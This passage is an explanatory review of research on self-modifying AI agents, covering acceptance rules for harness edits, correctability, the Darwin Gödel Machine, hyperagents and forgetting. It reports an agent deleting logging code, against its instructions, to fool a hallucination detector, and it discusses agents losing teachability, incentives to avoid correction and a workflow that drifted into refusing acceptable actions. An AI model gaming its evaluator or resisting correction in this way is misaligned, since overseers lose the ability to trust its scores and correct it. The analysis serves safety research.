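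The bounds are also very loose for large neural networks. The VC dimension of such a network is hard to calculate, so the agent must use an upper estimate. For a common type of network with W parameters, the estimate grows like W log W. With a million parameters and all constants set to 1, the estimate is about 14 million, and an ε of 0.05 would require about 5.5 billion examples. Networks of this size often generalise well from far fewer, so a strict cap would forbid many networks that work.

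Wang and colleagues reply that they are concerned about an agent that keeps adding capacity on limited evidence until no worst-case guarantee remains, and that they don't claim large networks fail. But a large network trained on a modest dataset already lacks a useful guarantee of this kind. For such systems, the validation test probably matters more in practice than the capacity test.

The theorem also does not address whether the agent keeps its goals. Risk measures how well a classifier predicts the labels, while utility determines which edits the agent prefers. An accurate model of which payments look suspicious is as useful to a fraudster as to a bank, and an agent could switch from serving the bank to serving the fraudster without any change in its risk or VC dimension.

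### A theory for agents that edit their harness

Many current agents leave the model's weights unchanged and edit its harness (its prompts, code, tools and workflow). *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models this case without using VC dimension. The agent at step k is A_k = (M, C_k), where M is now the fixed language model and C_k is the harness. The agent proposes edits after seeing its own failures, so an edit may fix those failures but break something else.

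They divide the agent's tasks into failed and retained ones. Because a language model's output varies, a task that fails 30% of the time counts as 0.3 of a failed task and 0.7 of a retained one. Let Z be the overall failure rate. Let L be Z times the average gain in reward on failed tasks, and let D be the average size of the change on retained tasks, in either direction. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If D is at most δ, then

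overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

For example, suppose an agent fails 40% of the time and an edit raises the reward on failed tasks by 0.3 on average, so L is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If the reward on retained tasks, the other 60%, changes by at most 0.1 on average, the overall gain is at least 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06. If it may change by 0.2, the lower bound falls to zero and the edit is no longer guaranteed to improve the agent.

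An average can hide a large loss on a small group of tasks. With δ = 0.05, a group that makes up 5% of the retained tasks could go from certain success to certain failure.

The agent has to estimate L, D and Z from tests. Cai and colleagues' acceptance rule is also called Two-Gate, but it differs from the rule above. It requires an estimated L of at least τ, an estimated D of at most δ, and

Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0

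where Ẑ is the estimated failure rate and the ε terms are the margins of error. In the example, with τ = 0.12 and every margin at 0.01, Δ is 0.043. The chance of accepting an edit whose true gain is below Δ is at most a chosen limit. Over many edits, the total gain is at least the sum of the Δ values, unless one of the estimates fails. After each accepted edit the agent needs new reference data, because the old records describe the failures of the previous version.

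This rule stops working when the agent becomes good enough. It can accept further edits only if the agent's expected reward is below

1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

where ε combines the measurement errors. If the reward is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure, δ is 0.1 and there is no measurement error, the ceiling is 1/1.1, or a success rate of about 91%. An agent at that level can gain at most 9 percentage points, and the rule assumes that an edit may lose as much on retained tasks. An error of 0.05 lowers the ceiling to about 86%.

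The ceiling comes from the rule, not the agent. Cai and colleagues describe another rule that subtracts each edit's measured losses instead of the largest loss allowed. This rule can accept a harmless improvement above the old ceiling if the tests are precise enough.

A reliable test of the new agent needs more runs as the remaining room for improvement, u, shrinks. Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case it needs at least Z/(10u) runs on average. With Z = 0.2 and u = 0.01 this bound is only two runs, so it shows how the required number grows but not how large it actually is. The test they construct needs a sample size that grows roughly as 1/u², so halving u roughly quadruples it.

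### Good edits that fail the test

Self-improvement can stall because the agent rarely proposes good edits or because the test rejects them. If each proposal has a probability P of meeting a given target, the chance that at least one of N independent proposals meets it is

1 − (1 − P)^N

With P = 0.05 and 20 proposals, this is 64%. No acceptance rule can raise the chance of adopting such an edit above that.

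Cai and colleagues tried to separate the two causes on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. A fixed language model proposed 96 edits to its harness in each of three ways: independently, with revision but no information about correct answers, and with feedback on outcomes. The researchers used 48 validation tasks for the acceptance test, then ran every valid candidate three times on each of 56 other tasks.

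| How the agent proposed edits | Share that met the target in the later runs | Accepted by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 38.5% | 2 of 96 |
| Revision without answers | 26.0% | 0 of 96 |
| Revision with feedback | 34.4% | 0 of 96 |

This suggests that the test was the main obstacle, but the shares are uncertain, and some edits may have met the target by luck. The target was also loose. It required L of at least 0.05 and allowed D of up to 0.50, which guarantees an overall gain only if the agent fails more than 90% of the time.

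The clearest case is a rejected edit. The first test estimated its L at 0.146, but the lower limit of that estimate was 0.038, just below the 0.05 threshold. Further runs showed with 95% confidence that L was at least 0.055 and the overall gain at least 0.056 on the tasks tested. The agent might have kept the edit if the validation set had been larger.

Unlike the VC theorem, this theory includes a result about goals. If the reward never differs by more than e from what the designers value, a reward gain of γ means a real gain of at least γ − 2e. In the earlier example, the guaranteed reward gain of 0.06 means a real gain of at least 0.02 if e is 0.02, but guarantees no real gain if e is 0.05. The 2e is subtracted only once for a whole series of edits, since the reward function stays the same throughout. Establishing e is hard, because a capable agent may find exactly the situations in which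 the reward is wrong.

### Remaining correctable

If nobody can rule out errors in the reward, people need to be able to correct the agent later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a safe self-modifying agent must therefore behave acceptably now and also be "teachable", meaning it can still learn from new human information after any series of permitted self-modifications. Passing a behavioural test shows only that the current version behaves acceptably.

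An agent can lose teachability without any wish to resist correction. Wang and colleagues describe three ways:

- **It can no longer represent the correction.** An agent that drops the distinction between consent and compliance to save memory can't learn a rule that depends on it.
- **Corrections no longer move it.** If each correction closes half the distance to the right answer, four are enough to close 90% of it. If the agent cuts this fraction to 1%, it needs 230.
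- **It rejects edits that would restore its ability to learn.** Its acceptance rule may treat them as a loss of performance.

They also expect agents to have a reason to make such changes, because corrections can lower an agent's expected utility. The realistic agent keeps its utility function for a similar reason. The reason to avoid corrections applies only to agents that foresee the effect of corrections and judge them by their present goals.

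A capacity limit is not enough to keep an agent teachable. An agent that has reduced itself to one unchangeable classifier has a VC dimension of 0 and meets the learnability condition perfectly, because its only classifier is also the best in its class. Yet no evidence can change its predictions. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that, in addition to limiting its capacity, the agent should reject any edit that makes it respond too weakly to corrections. They also suggest reserving some capacity for corrections so that ordinary optimisation can't use it up.

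Wang and colleagues' experiment, which they call a toy example, adds little support to their argument for teachability. They trained a classifier on artificial data and reached 91.7% accuracy when they stopped early and 91.5% when they kept going. A fixed set of corrections then raised accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in the first case and 0.44 in the second, but the reported uncertainties, ±0.39 and ±0.33, are several times larger than the 0.06-point difference between the two gains. The experiment also involved no self-modification.

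Wang and colleagues agree that hard limits on what an agent may do are necessary, but argue that these limits can only block actions and don't help the agent adapt when rules or circumstances change. This is their reply to the objection that hard limits are safer than relying on the agent's ability to learn. They accept a second objection, that staying adaptable reduces performance, and compare the loss to keeping a braking distance.

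Teachability can also make an agent easier to corrupt. The agent in Tallam's experiment learned readily from users who rewarded speed, but those users were not necessarily the right people to learn from. A useful standard would have to measure whether an agent responds to good evidence and resists bad evidence, which is harder than measuring whether it responds at all.

Wang and colleagues suggest testing correctability directly by giving the agent a fixed set of corrections and measuring how far its behaviour changes. The change should also generalise. For example, the owner of an OpenClaw agent could tell a copy of the agent to ask before deleting files, then check whether the copy also asks before overwriting them. If it asks only before deleting, it has learned that one correction without the reason behind it.

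## How well do the models describe today's self-modifying systems?

Most systems that rewrite themselves today are language-model agents that edit their own code and then test the result. An early example, Gödel Agent (2024), changes its own program while it runs. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it does this by monkey patching, or swapping functions in memory. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups Gödel Agent with the hyperagents of 2026 because both can also edit the procedure that makes the edits.

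### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that edits its own Python code. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. The weights of its language model never change. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads logs of the parent's failures on a benchmark and proposes one new feature.
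3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes the benchmark, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

This acceptance rule doesn't require an improvement, so a worse agent can join the archive. The score only affects how often the system picks an agent as a parent. An agent with success rate α and *n* working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^{−10(α − 0.5)}) · 1/(1 + n)

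and its chance of selection is proportional to this weight. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine children has a weight of 0.05. A childless agent that solves only a fifth has almost the same weight, 0.047. The original Gödel machine has to get every rewrite right because it overwrites itself, but the DGM can afford bad rewrites because the old versions remain in the archive.

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. They scored the agents on up to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and up to 50 from Polyglot.

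| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

An open-source agent designed by people, OpenHands, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks.

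The archive made the largest difference. Letting the reviser improve added about 10 points, more than in the similar test in *SelfSearch*. But one SWE-bench run of the full DGM took two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $733 per percentage point gained. The version in which the starting agent makes all the edits cost $10,000, or $526 per point. This cheaper version might have done better with an equal budget, although its gains had tapered off early.

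Some of the edits also helped on other tasks and with a newer model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent that evolved on Polyglot. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of its SWE-bench tasks and the starting agent solved 19.0%.

On Polyglot, the edits carried over to other models much less well. They raised the score by 16.5 points with o3-mini, the model used for the tests during the run, but by only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the edits probably made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the other two models didn't have, though Zhang and colleagues count the results as gains that generalise.

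### Judging an agent by its descendants

Two ancestors of the DGM's best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so an agent's current score can be a poor predictor of its descendants' scores.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) addresses this by evaluating an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks and its two children solve 40% and 42%, while agent B solves 40% and its children solve 52% and 56%. The DGM's formula gives A a higher weight than B (0.17 against 0.09), even though B's clade has the higher average score (49% against 44%).

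*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the clade measure as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. Like the clade measure, a Gödel machine's utility counts the later rewrites that a rewrite makes possible. The success-story algorithm does something similar with rewards. All such measures need time, because a new agent has no descendants to judge it by.

### Hyperagents

The DGM can get better at improving itself because editing its own code is a coding task. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not become better at editing its own code as a result. The DGM's designers also wrote the instructions for step 2 for coding, and the DGM does not change them.

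*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. A hyperagent is one editable program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The system keeps the DGM's archive. In the main experiments, the hyperagents couldn't change how the system selected parents or scored agents.

They tested hyperagents on two tasks outside coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. In the robot task, the agents practised writing reward functions for walking, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median scores on held-out tests over five runs of 100 rounds, with 95% confidence intervals.

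| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| The original meta agent makes all the edits | 0 (0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0 (0–0.560) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0 (0–0.510) | 0 (0–0.090) |
| DGM that people adapted to each task | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

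The rise from 0 to 0.710 is less impressive than it looks, because the starting agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. One hyperagent's notes describe a version that accepted 94% of papers and was right about 52% of them, so an agent could get most of the way to 0.710 by learning the format and nearly always answering "accept".

The fairest comparison is with the DGM that people adapted by hand. Hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but the differences weren't statistically significant. On coding, they raised the full Polyglot score from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's. The evidence suggests that hyperagents can replace the manual work of adapting the system to a new task, but it doesn't show that they do it better than people.

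Zhang and colleagues also measured skill at improving agents separately from skill at the task itself. They took hyperagents from the earlier runs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent for a new task, which was grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

| Taken from the earlier runs | Median gain on the new task |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 |
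| The meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Schmidhuber and colleagues had found it hard to tell how much their agents learned to modify themselves better, which is much clearer in this experiment. The meta agents had written tools to track scores across versions and store lessons from past edits. In the common form, they had improved C, the part of the agent that monitors its own processing.

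The head start didn't last over 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing. Hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The 0.640 is also barely above the 0.630 that frozen meta agents had reached in 50 rounds. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

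### Changing the weights

Unlike the DGM and hyperagents, SEAL (self-adapting language models, 2025) changes the language model's weights. The model writes its own training data and can specify settings for the update, which a standard fine-tuning procedure then carries out. During development, a reinforcement-learning loop rewards the model for writing data that makes the updated model perform better.

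The next table puts these systems beside OpenClaw.

| System | What changes | Who proposes changes | Acceptance rule | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | The agent's code | o1 suggests a feature and the agent writes it | The new agent runs and can edit code | Model weights, archive rules, benchmark |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The agent | No proof, and a clade score guides the search | The method of scoring clades |
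| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including the code that makes edits | The meta agent | The new agent joins the archive after testing | Model weights, choice of parents, scoring |
| SEAL | Model weights | The model, by writing training data | The outer loop rewards updates that raise performance | The fine-tuning procedure and the reward |
| OpenClaw | SOUL.md and other text files | The agent, sometimes at a user's request | None, unless the owner reviews edits | Model weights and surrounding software |

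By Koch's classification, all of these changes are at most structural, because each system's criterion for judging changes stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues report preliminary results for hyperagents that also edit how the system selects parents, a step toward changing the criterion.

### Does restoring an agent's description restore its behaviour?

Earlier we saw Tallam's finding that 0.68 of a personality change remained after he restored an agent's original self-description. He calls this number a hysteresis ratio:

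H = (distance from original behaviour after restoring) / (distance before restoring)

A ratio of 0 means that restoring the text restored the behaviour, and a ratio of 1 means that it had no effect.

The judge, GPT-4.1, came from the same model family as the agent. The agent's decisiveness score was 7.0 both with the edited text alone and after the agent had added memories, so the memories had no visible effect on this score until the original text was restored. After that, the agent behaved less like its own description, and a separate score for how well its answers matched the active text fell from 7.0 to 3.6.

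Tallam then ran a pilot without a judge, using GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and three repetitions. He measured distance by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80.

The pilot behind these figures used different memories, 50 general technical questions and answers unrelated to either personality, so it isn't a true replication. If unrelated memories produce a ratio of about 0.8, a high ratio doesn't show that an agent remembers its edited self. Adding any text to the model's context might move its answers about as far. With GPT-4o mini, the average distance from the untouched agent was 0.153 with the edited description alone, and 0.149 with the original description plus the unrelated memories. The memories may also have encouraged short answers. The restored agent wrote 575 characters on average, compared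 with 1,580 for the untouched agent.

Tallam says that the pilot can't separate lasting personality change from a general effect of context. The first experiment has the opposite problem, because its memories recorded users asking for speed. Giving some agents relevant memories and others unrelated ones of the same length and style would be more informative than either experiment.

### Do agents lose old skills?

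*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines "capability erosion" as a rise in an agent's average loss on earlier tasks when it adapts to new ones. Suppose an agent has one parameter, θ, and its loss is θ² on old tasks and (θ − 1.5)² on new ones. If θ starts at 0 and the agent adapts only to the new tasks, θ ends at 1.5 and the loss on the old tasks rises from 0 to 2.25.

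The proposed remedy is to penalize the agent for disrupting whatever supported its earlier skills. If the penalty in this example is θ², the agent stops at θ = 0.75, where both losses are 0.56, so it forgets less but also learns less than it would without the penalty.

They tested the remedy on four kinds of self-modification. The table gives one result for each, measured on earlier or simpler tasks after the agent had adapted to new ones.

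| What the agent changed | Tasks | Ordinary updates | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Simple customer-service requests (GPT-5.1) | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Stored skills | Algebra (GPT-5 nano) | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Model weights | Anatomy questions (Llama 3.2 3B) | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Memory | Three areas of mathematics (average of two models) | 81.6% | 83.3% |

These numbers compare two ways of updating an agent, so by themselves they don't show how much the agent forgot. The clearest before-and-after result is for memory, where the average was 83.9% before the new tasks. Ordinary updates lowered it by 2.3 points and protected updates by about 0.7 (calculated before rounding). These losses are real but small for a single change of tasks.

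The largest gap in the table is also the least certain, because it comes from one round of testing on only 68 simple customer-service requests. The percentages correspond to 27 solved with ordinary updates and 35 with protection. The protected workflow also did better on the complex requests that both had adapted to, by 33.4% to 23.9%. If forgetting were the whole explanation, we would expect the unprotected workflow to do at least as well on those newer tasks, so some of its edits were probably bad.

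Yu and colleagues describe an example of drift, in which such edits accumulate. When a complex request failed, the optimiser often added another check to the workflow. A single check could prevent an error, but after many additions the workflow rejected acceptable actions and ended conversations it could have rescued.

The protection may not prevent drift over a long series of tasks. For model weights, the penalty measures distance from the previous version, so small changes can still add up. For workflows, the behaviour to be preserved comes from the first version, which limits the total change more firmly.

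### Which assumptions hold?

In the decision-theoretic models, an agent compares possible futures using a utility function. In the DGM, the search program uses a stated score to select parents, but the agent that writes the edit is a language model following an instruction to add a feature. Nothing makes it calculate the expected score, so we can't use the theorem about realistic agents to predict whether it would keep a goal. The researchers measured task success in the DGM and hyperagent experiments, but they report no test of whether later versions pursue the same goals as the first.

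Most of the models also need a fixed evaluator. The DGM has one, but in one experiment an agent got around it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues wanted the DGM to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from inventing tool calls by writing out a command and its supposed results without running anything. Real calls left markers in the log, so to detect invented calls, the scoring code looked for copies of these markers in the model's own text. One agent got a perfect score of 2 by deleting the code that produced the markers, although its instructions said not to change the markers. Another found a legitimate partial solution and scored 1.67.

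The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and no agent altered it. The first agent instead changed the evidence that the scorer relied on, as does the chess agent that makes its game program send a reward of 1. An evaluator therefore meets the models' requirement of being fixed only if the agent can't alter its code or control the records it reads.

The statistical models assume that test cases are independent of the choices the agent makes. The DGM breaks this assumption by testing agent after agent on the same tasks and reporting the best. Suppose 20 agents all have a true success rate of 30% and each takes 50 tests. By luck alone, the best will score about 42% on average. This may explain why the DGM's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the run's 50 tasks but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, whereas the starting agent scored about 14% on both. The model that proposed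 features for the SWE-bench run was also given the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits and found no sign that agents had memorised answers.

The DGM could not have met the standard of a Statistical Gödel Machine. By Hoeffding's formula, with 60 tasks and an error chance of 0.025, a single edit would have to raise the success rate by 35 percentage points, which is more than the 30 points gained over the whole SWE-bench run.

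The assumption that the environment can't write to the agent's parameters holds fairly well in these experiments, because the agents ran in isolated containers with time limits. It holds much less well for agents in everyday use. A user can edit an OpenClaw agent's files directly, and a company that hosts a model can replace it without changing its name. Tallam archived the output of the embedding model he used because the model could be replaced in this way.

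Some of the models' predictions have had at least a rough test:

- **Accepting only the best version can end the search too early.** The DGM did worse on both benchmarks when it always used the best agent so far as the parent.
- **A measured score can rise while the designers' real aim goes unmet.** The agent that deleted the markers is a clear case, though each agent in that experiment faced only three tasks.
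- **Without a limit on capacity, no number of examples guarantees learning for every task.** Python can express any computable classifier, so the set of agents the DGM might reach has no useful limit. Its agents still improved on new tasks. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst case.

Other results remain untested. None of these systems acts only on proofs, so they can't show whether the Löbian obstacle matters in practice. To apply Eslami and Yu's stability budget, someone would first have to measure how quickly an agent's behaviour settles after each edit.

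### Laboratories whose models write their code

AI laboratories now use their models to write much of the code used to build the next models. Whether this is self-modification depends on what counts as the system. The model alone isn't modifying itself, because its weights stay the same while it writes the code. The whole laboratory, including its staff, is modifying itself, but it was already doing so when people wrote all the code.

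It is more useful to draw the boundary around the models and the automated training pipeline, leaving out the people. If people choose the experiments and approve each change, the models only propose changes and the acceptance rule stays outside the boundary, as it does when an OpenClaw owner reviews every edit to SOUL.md. If models also write the tests, review one another's code and decide which training runs succeeded, the acceptance rule is inside the boundary, and the system is much closer to a hyperagent. It could even control more of its own evaluation than the hyperagents in the main experiments, which couldn't change how they were scored.

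The share of code that models write is a poor guide to which of these cases applies. A model could write 90% of the lines under detailed instructions, or only the 1% that determines whether a new model counts as better. The share is also a poor measure of how much models speed up a project. If programming takes 40% of a project's time, a model that did all of it instantly would make the project only 1.67 times as fast.

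Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagined a DGM that rewrites its own training scripts and trains a new model, but they left this out because it would need too much computing power. An AI laboratory has enough computing power to do this, and it could track how far its models are modifying themselves by recording, for each accepted change, whether a person or a model proposed it, which of them wrote its test, and which approved it.
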